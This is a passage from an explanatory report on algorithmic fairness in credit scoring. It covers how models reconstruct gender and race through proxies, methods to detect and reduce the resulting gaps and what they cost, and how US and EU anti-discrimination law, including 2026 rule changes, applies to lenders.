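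Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example about work experience. Suppose that a woman with three years of experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five, and that a man with three is too risky. If about 80% of past borrowers are men, a model that isn't given gender learns mostly from men that three years is too little, so it rejects the woman. But the public Home Credit file has about twice as many women as men, so this explanation fits the experiment only if the training data had a different mix.

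The study's abstract gives two causes of the harm from leaving out gender. In logistic regression, the omission shifts the weights on features that correlate with gender. In the machine-learning models, which discriminated less and earned more, the harm came from changes in how the modellers' procedure built and selected features. Some features predict default only in combination with gender. If part-time work indicates risk in men but not in women, a selection method without gender detects only a weak average effect and may drop the feature, much as an overall ranking can drop rent history.

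Kelley and colleagues also tested remedies for lenders that may collect gender but not use it in decisions. Removing men's records from the training data, or adding women's, reduced discrimination. So did choosing the model's settings with gender included and then training the model without it. However, a model trained on rebalanced data still cannot distinguish women from men, so rebalancing changes its predictions for both. In the example with default rates of 8% and 12%, moving from 20% to 50% women lowers the blind PD from 11.2% to 10%. With a cut-off of 10.5%, the lender would then approve all applicants, even though the men's default rate of 12% is above the cut-off.

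The most effective remedy was to predict each applicant's gender using a model trained in a country that allows lenders to collect it. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, although if 80% of applicants were men, guessing "man" every time would already be 80% accurate. Using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A lender that does this deliberately reconstructs gender, so it can hardly describe its model as blind to it.

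### Race in US mortgages

More flexible models should be better at reconstructing race, but they also fit the real relationships between income, debt and default more closely. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (*Predictably Unequal*, 2022) tried to separate these two effects, which they call triangulation and flexibility. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models, then compared the default probabilities from the two types of model for each borrower.

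A model's flexibility alone can shift predicted probabilities of default (PDs) in favour of one group. In the next example, default depends only on income, and a traditional model has to fit a straight line through three income bands.

| Income | True default rate | PD, straight line | PD, flexible model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 11% | 12% | 100 | 300 |
| Middle | 4% | 6% | 4% | 250 | 150 |
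| High | 2% | 1% | 2% | 250 | 150 |

The flexible model estimates every applicant's probability of default (PD) correctly and learns nothing about group membership. Yet it lowers the estimated PD for 42% of group A and only 25% of group B. It raises group B's average PD by 0.25 percentage points and lowers group A's by the same amount.

To separate the effects, researchers can first add race to the traditional model. The improvement shows how much including race helps a simple model. They can then switch to the flexible model, keeping race as an input. Because the model already has race, any further improvement comes from flexibility rather than from reconstructing race. The size of each effect depends partly on which step comes first, but Fuster and colleagues write in a VoxEU column that the order did not affect their qualitative results. They attribute the changes mainly to flexibility.

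Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from machine learning. When Fuster and colleagues simulated how lenders would respond, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups but helped disadvantaged groups get approved. The income example shows how both can happen. A 5% cut-off would approve 25% of group B under the straight-line model and 50% under the flexible one, even though the group's average PD rises. Many middle-income applicants are safer than the straight-line model predicted, while low-income applicants who still get loans would pay more.

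If model flexibility causes most of the disparity, removing proxies for race will not eliminate it. A lender could go back to a cruder model, but would knowingly overcharge some borrowers and undercharge others. Better models also do not always widen gaps. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* describes a study of a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making outcomes less fair.

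### Finding and neutralising the responsible feature

When a blind model produces a gap between applicant groups, the lender has to show that the gap is more than chance and find the features behind it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, by Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, proposes a method for each task.

The test compares the number of approvals in each group with the number expected if approval were unrelated to group. Suppose a model approves 210 of 300 women and 560 of 700 men. The overall approval rate is 77%, so the expected numbers are 231 and 539. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, over approvals and refusals in both groups:

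$$\frac{21^2}{231} + \frac{21^2}{539} + \frac{21^2}{69} + \frac{21^2}{161} = 11.9$$

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so this model fails. Running the test on repayers alone checks equal opportunity. Adding the statistics for repayers and defaulters together checks equalized odds, which requires a higher threshold.

The researchers trained six kinds of model on German Credit. With gender included, most models failed most of the fairness tests. Without it, the neural network still failed on approval rates, with a p-value of about 0.01, and most of the other models passed. But a decision tree that had passed failed nearly every test when they slightly changed the range of settings they searched.

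To find the features responsible for that failure, they used what they call fairness partial dependence plots. They gave every applicant the same value of one feature, such as a loan duration of 12 months, kept the trained tree and all other features unchanged, and reran the test. They repeated this for each possible value and plotted the results. If the model passes at some value, the feature is a candidate for correction. The six candidates they found were loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, bank account status, and whether the applicant had a telephone.

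Dropping a candidate feature and retraining the tree often left approval rates unequal. This happened with credit history, purpose and savings, because a retrained model can switch to other features that carry the same information. Dropping account status removed the gap but lowered ROC-AUC from 0.839 to 0.673, and dropping duration removed it but lowered ROC-AUC to 0.802. Neutralising a feature in the existing tree worked better. When the researchers treated everyone as having no telephone, the p-value for equal approval rates rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and ROC-AUC fell only to 0.833.

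The example of the city and rural applicants shows why neutralising can work. If the lender sets every applicant's location to the city in the trained model, all renters get a PD of 8.8% and all owners 11.2%. Half of the renters and half of the owners are women, so the gap in approvals disappears, and because the model is already trained, it can't learn a substitute for location. But renters are no safer than owners in this example, so the lender now approves half of each sex on a basis unrelated to risk. A model can therefore pass the test because neutralising has distorted its predictions.

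The evidence from German Credit is weak because it relies on the miscoded sex variable and because the researchers tested the models on their training records. They also chose each neutral value because it made the model pass on those records, so it might fail on new applicants. To show that settings matter, they tried 891 combinations of them and found 33 trees of similar accuracy with unequal approval rates. But even if no tree treated the sexes differently, about 45 of the 891 would fail a test at the 5% level on average.

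The Taiwan credit card data provided a better test, with 17,408 clients for training and 8,575 for testing. Most of the blind models passed, but boosted trees failed on approval rates (p = 0.02). Setting every client's previous payment to 3,082 Taiwan dollars made the boosted trees pass, and ROC-AUC fell only from 0.770 to 0.767. Here too, the researchers picked the value using the test data, so a lender would need a third sample to confirm that it works.

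Neutralising a feature also changes how many applicants the model approves. The researchers report that neutralising still works when the lender moves the cut-off to keep the number of loans constant. On German Credit, removing the gap raised the cost of errors by 11.5 to 14.5% on average, depending on how expensive defaults were, although neutralising loan purpose reduced the cost by 8.7%.

### How to detect a proxy

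The most direct check for proxies is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 means the features contain almost no information about it. In the city and rural example, each feature alone scores 0.5 but the two together score 0.8, so checking features one at a time would miss the proxy. A high score means a lender's model could reconstruct the attribute, but it will do so only if the same information helps it predict default.

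Auditors therefore also need to compare people with the same outcome. The table shows how common three characteristics might be in two groups of equal size, where 5% of group A and 10% of group B default.

| Characteristic | A, repayers | A, defaulters | B, repayers | B, defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment last year | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Lives in the north | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
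| Low income | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Missed payments are slightly more common in group B, but only because more of its members default. They are equally common among repayers in both groups, so a model that relied on this feature alone would refuse repayers equally often in each group. Living in the north is a pure proxy. It doesn't predict default within either group, but a model blind to group membership would still use it, because 8.5% of northerners default, compared with 6.5% of southerners. Low income predicts default within each group and is also twice as common among B's repayers as among A's.

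Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, turn these comparisons into two scores. They use mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a set of features *X*, with outcome *Y*, protected attribute *A* and remaining features *Z*, the accuracy score is

$$v^{\text{Acc}} = I(Y; X \mid A, Z)$$

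This is the information about default that the lender would lose by dropping *X* if it still knew everything else, including the protected attribute. If no other features were available, the score would be zero for living in the north and positive for missed payments and low income. The discrimination score multiplies three quantities:

$$v^{D} = SI(Y; X, A) \times I(X; A) \times I(X; A \mid Y)$$

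The discrimination score for a feature *X* depends on the information about default that *X* and *A* share, how much *X* reveals about the group, and how much it still reveals among people with the same outcome. If any of these is zero, so is the score. Missed payments therefore score zero for discrimination, but living in the north does not. To account for overlap between features, Khodadadian and colleagues average each feature's contribution over different sets of features, as SHAP does for predictions.

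Another measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, can detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses. If women are common among the youngest and oldest applicants but rare in between, the correlation between age and sex could be zero even though age helps predict sex. The criterion compares every pair of applicants and checks whether those similar in age also tend to be similar in sex. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, mainly use it to measure how strongly attributes such as race and sex relate to the outcome, before anyone trains a model. On four datasets, including the Taiwan card data, stronger dependence went with larger gaps between groups, and some attributes that researchers routinely treat as sensitive produced no gap. They flag an attribute when its score reaches the median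 of all features in the dataset, so the result depends on which other features the lender has collected.

All these methods can identify living in the north as a feature to drop. Low income scores high on both accuracy and discrimination, and no statistic can determine whether a lender should use it. Using it makes the model better at recognising risk in both groups, but also leads it to refuse more of group B's reliable borrowers. Many of the strongest predictors of default, such as savings and time in a job, could raise the same problem.

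### Controlling inputs or judging outcomes

One response to proxies is to require lenders to justify every feature. Morse and Pence (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, argue that algorithms reduce discrimination from human prejudice, but that their opacity can make it easier to judge people by their group's average. They give two examples of inputs so closely tied to a protected group that using them differs little from using the group itself: hairstyle, and neighbourhood when lenders redline, or refuse to serve certain areas.

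With Robert Bartlett and other colleagues, Morse developed the input accountability test to apply this idea to less obvious features. The lender removes the part of a feature that relates to a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and checks whether the remainder still correlates with the protected attribute. If it does, the lender must not use the feature. (*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* describes a version that instead predicts default from the feature and tests the prediction errors. Where women and men default at different rates, that version could exclude a feature that has nothing to do with sex.)

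The test gives lenders a clear rule to apply before they refuse anyone. With large datasets, however, it can reject harmless features because default is a noisy measure of creditworthiness. Suppose a feature is equally common among women and men and has a correlation of 0.15 with default. If the two groups have default rates of 8% and 12%, removing the part of the feature related to default leaves a correlation with sex of about 0.01. That is too small to detect among 2,000 borrowers but highly significant among 300,000, so the lender would have to drop the feature. The test also examines features one at a time, so it could pass both location and renting in the earlier example.

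A method by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor handles proxies without excluding any permitted feature. The lender trains a model that includes the protected attribute, so that the other features don't absorb its effect, and then scores every applicant using the same average value for that attribute. In the city and rural example, location and renting would have no effect on this model's predictions, and everyone would get a PD of 10%. The model would no longer reconstruct sex, but at a 9% cut-off the lender would also refuse the 800 women whom the blind boosted trees would have approved.

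Critics of input rules argue that lenders and regulators should look at results. In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that regulators can tell little about how a model will affect different groups from the restrictions on its inputs, and should test its decisions instead. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues go further in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), arguing that even a decision-maker who cares about equity should predict as accurately as possible, using race as an input, and then pursue equity through the choice of cut-offs.

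The results on gender support this view, but they concern a group that repays better than a blind model predicts. If a group defaults more often than its other features suggest, adding the attribute would raise its PDs, and the lender would refuse more of its applicants unless it also adjusted the cut-offs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues propose both steps, and a lender that took only the first could harm the people the proposal was meant to help. Using the attribute is also open to objection on principle, since a man with a spotless record could be refused a loan that an otherwise identical woman would get, purely because other men default more often.

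Judging outcomes also has practical difficulties. The regulator has to choose between fairness measures that conflict, and lenders rarely know whether refused applicants would have repaid. But checking whether a rule about inputs has worked requires the same kind of audit. Both approaches therefore require someone to know applicants' sex and race. Kelley and colleagues recommend that lenders at least be free to collect these attributes to measure discrimination, even where their models are not allowed to use them.

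## Reducing gaps between groups: methods, costs and legal limits

A lender that knows which groups its applicants belong to can also try to narrow the gaps it finds. It can change the training data, the way the model trains, or the decisions it bases on the PDs. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The lender can also train many models and choose one with a small gap. Each method uses group membership at a different point, which affects whether the lender is allowed to use that method.

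### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing gives each past borrower a weight, chosen so that group and default are unrelated in the weighted data. For a borrower in group *a* with outcome *y*, the weight is

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of borrowers who would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. The table applies the formula to the 10,000 borrowers from the resampling example, 5% of whom defaulted.

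| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 6,750 | 6,650 | 0.985 |
| Group A, defaulted | 250 | 350 | 1.40 |
| Group B, repaid | 2,750 | 2,850 | 1.036 |
| Group B, defaulted | 250 | 150 | 0.60 |

After reweighing, both groups have a weighted default rate of 5%, instead of 3.6% in A and 8.3% in B. Unlike Fair-SMOTE, reweighing keeps the overall default rate and each group's share of the data the same, so it doesn't cause a sharp rise in refusals.

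Weighting the data deliberately makes the predicted probabilities of default (PDs) wrong. If the model uses group membership and fits the weighted data perfectly, a lender applying a 15% cut-off to its PDs would refuse members of group A whose true PD is above 11.0% and members of group B whose true PD is above 23.4%. A model that does not use group membership can make this adjustment only through features that differ between the groups, so the effect is weaker. In both cases the PDs are unsuitable for setting prices, and recalibrating them separately for each group would undo much of the adjustment.

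Reweighing doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. If low income predicts default within both groups but is more common in one, the model will still reject a larger share of that group's applicants.

The weights are also unreliable when a group has few defaulters. If the overall default rate is 5%, the defaulters in a group of 800 borrowers with 32 defaults would each get a weight of 40/32, or 1.25. Another sample from the same population could easily contain 22 defaults or 42, giving weights of 1.82 or 0.95, so chance alone could decide whether reweighing makes the group look riskier or safer.

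### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two models. A predictor estimates each borrower's PD, and an adversary tries to guess the borrower's group from that PD. The two train in turn. The adversary learns to guess better, and the predictor learns to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} - \lambda \times \text{adversary's loss}$$

Training therefore rewards the predictor for accurate PDs and for the adversary's errors in predicting the group. A larger λ gives more weight to the adversary's errors. If the lender wants equalized odds instead of equal approval rates, the adversary also receives each borrower's actual default outcome as an input. The PDs then help the adversary only if they differ between groups among borrowers with the same outcome.

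The example of the city and rural applicants shows how hiding the group can harm women. The blind boosted trees gave a PD of 8.8% to 1,000 people, 800 of them women, and a PD of 11.2% to another 1,000, 800 of them men. An adversary that guessed "woman" for the lower PD and "man" for the higher would be right 80% of the time. The predictor can reduce that accuracy to chance only by giving everybody a PD of 10%. At a cut-off of 9%, the lender would then refuse everybody, which makes the approval rates equal but denies loans to the 800 women whom the original model approved.

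Rare defaults also limit the equalized-odds version. If 5% of borrowers default, 95% of the adversary's examples are repayers, so training mostly narrows the gap in false rejections. The gap in missed defaults has little influence on training unless the lender gives defaulters extra weight.

### Separate cut-offs

Changing one group's cut-off is the simplest method because it needs no retraining. The next table uses the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants with known PDs, where a repaid loan earned $900 and a default cost $5,100. Group A's cut-off stays at 15%, and group B's rises to 30%.

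| | 15% for both groups | 15% for A, 30% for B |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate, A and B | 7.9% and 25.0% | 7.9% and 6.8% |
| Missed default rate, A and B | 57.4% and 32.8% | 57.4% and 66.4% |
| Approval ratio | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Lender's profit | $996,000 | $936,000 |

The change gives loans to 200 more people in group B, of whom 160 repay and 40 default. The lender loses $60,000, or 6% of its profit, and the 40 defaulters may also be worse off. Raising the cut-off to 30% for everyone would cost more, $81,000, and would still leave a gap of 4.9 points in false rejections. But it would hold everyone to the same standard. With separate cut-offs, an applicant with a PD of 20% gets a loan in group B but is refused one in group A.

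Some other methods have much the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group. Reject-option classification changes only the decisions near the cut-off. Within a PD band of, say, 12% to 18%, it approves everyone in the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else, which amounts to a cut-off of 18% for the disadvantaged group and 12% for the rest. Equalized-odds post-processing changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise both error rates between groups. Two applicants from the same group with the same PD can then get different answers, which a lender would find hard to explain to the one it refused.

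### Searching among similar models

Many different models can predict default almost equally well while treating groups differently. A lender can therefore train many models with different features or settings, discard those that fall below a minimum ROC-AUC or profit, and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. The lender needs group membership only to compare the finished models.

With hundreds of features there are too many combinations to try. Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023), in *REFRESH*, propose a shortcut for lenders that have already selected features for accuracy. It has five steps:

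1. Sort all the available features, including the ones the lender dropped, into sets of strongly correlated features.
2. Train one model on everything and calculate each feature's SHAP value for each applicant, meaning its share of that applicant's prediction.
3. For each set, subtract its SHAP values from every applicant's PD. This approximates the PDs of a model trained without the set.
4. Calculate the gap between groups that these approximate PDs would produce, and rank the sets by it.
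5. Take the lender's existing features, remove some from the sets that widen the gap, and add some from the sets that narrow it. Then train and test these new models properly.

The approximation has to be applied to sets of features, because a retrained model can replace a single dropped feature with a similar one. Sharma and colleagues found that the approximation always predicted a lower ROC-AUC than the retrained model achieved when they removed single features, but came fairly close when they removed whole sets. Neutralising a feature in a finished model is different, because the lender avoids retraining.

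A third party can do the fourth step and report only a score for each set, so the model's developers never need to see anyone's race or sex.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on the Home Credit data, which had 466 features after processing. Their original model used 184. They added and removed up to 50 features in steps of five, which produced 121 models. Several narrowed the gap in predictions but had a lower ROC-AUC, and one improved slightly on both.

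The size of the best improvement is unclear. The paper reports a gap of 0.027 for the fairest model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.788, whereas more restricted searches found gaps of 0.269 to 0.274, with ROC-AUCs of about 0.796. A misplaced decimal point could explain the tenfold difference. If the true gap was 0.267, the fairest model would narrow the gap by only 0.002 to 0.007 while lowering ROC-AUC by about 0.008.

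### What smaller gaps cost

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann compared how pre-, in- and post-processing methods affect lenders' profit, using seven credit datasets. They found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost, and that in-processing methods balanced profit and fairness well. Opposite gaps can cancel out in their fairness measure, so some models may have been less fair than they appeared.

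Narrowing a gap costs a lender little at first, because applicants near the cut-off earn it almost nothing. Each further step costs more, because it means approving riskier applicants. With the $900 gain and $5,100 loss, approving someone with a PD of 16% loses $60 on average. The average loss is $300 at a PD of 20% and $1,500 at 40%.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports similarly low costs from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Within 12 months, 15.2% of the loans defaulted. The lender didn't record ethnicity, so Alcarva used surname origins and postcode clusters to identify a disadvantaged group.

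Logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.734 and an approval ratio of 0.67. A neural network predicted better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.792, but its approval ratio was lower, at 0.58. Reweighing raised the approval ratio for logistic regression to 0.85 and lowered its ROC-AUC by 0.011. Boosted trees with adversarial training had an approval ratio of 0.84 and a ROC-AUC of 0.765, and reject-option adjustment raised the neural network's approval ratio to 0.81.

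These figures need caution, because some of them can't all be right:

- Alcarva reports that logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often. Together with a ratio of 0.67, that implies approval rates of about 12% and 17%. But almost 85% of applicants repaid, so a model that approved so few could be right at most a third of the time, and the reported accuracy is 78.5%. If the two rates are really shares of predicted defaults, the model refused the disadvantaged group *less* often.
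- The Brier score for logistic regression is 0.162, which the paper calls good calibration. Giving every applicant a PD of 15.2% would score 0.129, which is better.
- The paper says that no group features were inputs, yet it lists a coefficient for the disadvantaged group in the logistic regression.

The study therefore can't show how much a smaller gap costs the lender, even though its conclusion agrees with that of Kozodoi and colleagues. ROC-AUC is also a poor measure of that cost. In the example with separate cut-offs, the lender lost $60,000 even though the PDs and the ROC-AUC didn't change.

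### Less discriminatory alternatives

In US law, the search for a fairer model grew out of disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice because it harms a protected group. Under the standard that applied to all lending until July 2026, a lender could defend such a practice by showing it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap between groups, would have met that need about as well.

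A lender's failure to find a less discriminatory model doesn't prove that none exists, since the lender may not have looked hard enough. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) addresses this problem for linear models. It sets limits on a model's error rates to represent the business need, then uses an exact optimisation method to find the linear model with the smallest gap within those limits. The method either produces a better model or certifies that there is none, which would be useful to both plaintiffs and lenders defending themselves. But the certificate covers only linear models with the given features on the given data, so a boosted-tree model, or one with rent history added, might still do better.

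In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) identify a problem with defining a less discriminatory alternative by its results on past data. Once the outcomes are known, someone can nearly always construct a better model. For example, if the lender's model refused a reliable borrower in group B, they could add a rule that approves anyone with exactly that person's features. The new model is more accurate and has a smaller gap on the old data, but the rule will probably never apply to a new applicant. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition won't work, and that courts need a standard for what a reasonable search involves. They also find mathematical and computational limits on such searches, though they consider these limits weak.

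A milder version of this problem affects every search. Suppose 121 models all have a true gap of 5 points in false rejections, and the lender measures each gap with a standard error of 1.1 points, as in the audit example. If the errors were independent, the model with the smallest measured gap would appear to have a gap of about 2 points, but its gap would still be 5 points in use. For missed defaults, with only 32 defaulters in the smaller group, the smallest measured gap could be more than 20 points below that model's true gap. Models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it can still be serious. When Yalcin and colleagues retested the most equal models from their search on a larger sample, most of the apparent equality disappeared.

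To guard against this, a lender should choose the model on one sample and measure its gap between groups on another that was not used in the choice. It should keep measuring after launch, because a change in who applies can reopen a gap that had really closed. For instance, a new advertising campaign might bring in more young applicants with short credit files.

### What US law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all kinds of credit. It forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Treating two people differently because of such a characteristic is disparate treatment, and it is unlawful even if the lender means to help a disadvantaged group. (Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as it doesn't count against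 applicants aged 62 or over.)

Separate cut-offs by race or sex carry the clearest legal risk, because two applicants with the same PD can get different decisions. Reject-option adjustment and models that take race or sex as an input have the same problem. Reweighing and adversarial training use group membership only during training, and a model search uses it only to compare finished models. With these methods, every applicant faces the same model and cut-off, which should be easier to defend. But the lender still chose the model partly for its effect on a group, and opponents of disparate-impact law object to that too.

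Special purpose credit programs once gave lenders a recognised way to use such characteristics openly. These programs lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, added restrictions for profit-making lenders. They can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

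The same rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, effective 21 July 2026. Under the official commentary, neutral criteria now break the law only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. The word "advantaging" could matter for methods like REFRESH, since a rejected applicant might argue that a lender designed a proxy by adding features to raise one group's approvals. The lender would have a stronger answer if those features also predicted repayment and it had documented why it chose them.

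Other federal bodies have taken the same position. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against car dealers and other non-bank lenders, announced that it would no longer pursue any disparate-impact claims. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also criticises BISG, the method that infers race from surnames and addresses, as unreliable. The FTC adopted the policy 2–0 and eased some obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers.

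Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws:

- The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home improvement. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in a case called *Inclusive Communities*, that it allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but NCLC argues that they would remain available, because they rest on the Act itself.
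- State laws can cover car loans, credit cards and personal loans as well. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May.
- California's legislature passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing, as Place (2026) reported on 3 September in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. It still had to get past the governor at that point, so lenders there need to check whether it became law.

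A national lender therefore can't safely stop testing for disparate impact. The federal position could also change. The FTC says its statement binds neither the agency nor the public, and borrowers have five years to sue under ECOA, so a future court or administration could examine loans lenders make now.

### The dispute over the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Plaintiffs in two federal lawsuits are seeking to have the CFPB's rule struck down. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. They are challenging the rule's removal of disparate impact, its limits on special purpose programs, and its narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying.

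The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action as well as the motive. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable", a home because of race. ECOA has no comparable phrase; it forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The CFPB adds that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote disparate impact into the regulation in 1977, relied only on congressional committee reports and never analysed the text of the law.

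Opponents answer that "on the basis of" includes effects. The Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress passed ECOA three years later. A 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices and cites *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the law to intentional discrimination and declined to pass them.

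The opponents' best argument comes from another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which forbids discrimination in home loans. Like ECOA, section 805 has no phrase about effects, but the Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this point and relied on an earlier case about school funding, in which a neighbouring clause of the statute did mention effects. ECOA has no such clause. This difference is real, but the CFPB must still argue that two laws on lending discrimination with very similar wording mean different things.

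The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims. Comments on the proposed rule cite one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, as having held that it does. Other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the judges in these cases could reject the CFPB's view.

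The two sides also disagree about how disparate-impact law affects lenders. The FTC argues that fear of liability pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race, which it says is itself discrimination and may violate the Constitution. It adds that a disparity can reflect differences that arose outside the institution. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, argues in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that removing the disparate-impact standard will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programs. Consumer groups and state attorneys general told the CFPB that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

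The modelling evidence gives some support to both sides. Perfectly accurate PDs can produce a large gap when default rates differ between groups, so a gap alone doesn't show that a lender did anything wrong. But a model that doesn't use sex as an input can also refuse hundreds of reliable women because it fails to separate their risk from men's. This loses the lender money and can happen without anyone intending it, so a rule that covers only intentional discrimination would miss it. The older standard was meant to separate the two cases by testing whether the practice served a business need and whether a fairer one would have served it as well.

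### What EU law requires

EU law still prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex in services such as lending, under Directive 2000/43/EC on racial equality and Directive 2004/113/EC on equal treatment of men and women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Separate cut-offs by sex would be risky in the EU as well. Alcarva cites the *Test-Achats* ruling, in which the EU Court of Justice barred insurers from setting prices by gender even where gender predicts claims.

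The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies as high-risk any AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and correct them. A lender must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant refused on the basis of the system's output can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

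The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Lenders should confirm that date in the current consolidated text.

A lender has to measure a bias before it can correct it, so Article 10(5) of the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from being passed to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not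 in this category, so a lender can test for gaps between men and women, or between young and old applicants, under the ordinary data-protection rules.

The exception lets a developer use ethnicity to compare models and arguably to reweight training data. It doesn't let a lender use ethnicity to decide individual applications. The Act also sets no maximum gap and doesn't specify a fairness measure, so each lender has to choose one and be ready to justify it.

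## Evidence from lenders' actual decisions

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on past loans and did not affect who got a loan. In studies of real lending, researchers can measure whom lenders refuse and what borrowers pay, but they rarely see the lender's model. They can show that a gap between applicant groups exists, and sometimes whether people or software produced it, but seldom which step in building the model caused it.

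### Refusals and prices in US mortgages

Lenders refuse Black mortgage applicants about twice as often as white ones. NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) gives yearly rates from the HMDA data.

| Year | White | Black | Hispanic | Gap, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 20.1% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 16.4 points |
| 2008 | 26.6% | 49.4% | 42.9% | 22.8 points |
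| 2017 | 15.8% | 30.3% | 22.2% | 14.5 points |
| Latest in the series | 14.0% | 27.4% | 20.1% | 13.4 points |

The gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants has narrowed in percentage points since 2004, but the ratio of the two rates has risen slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0. *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025* (Bhatia, 2026) reports only overall denial rates for 2025, which were 22.0% for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and 16.1% for loans to military families.

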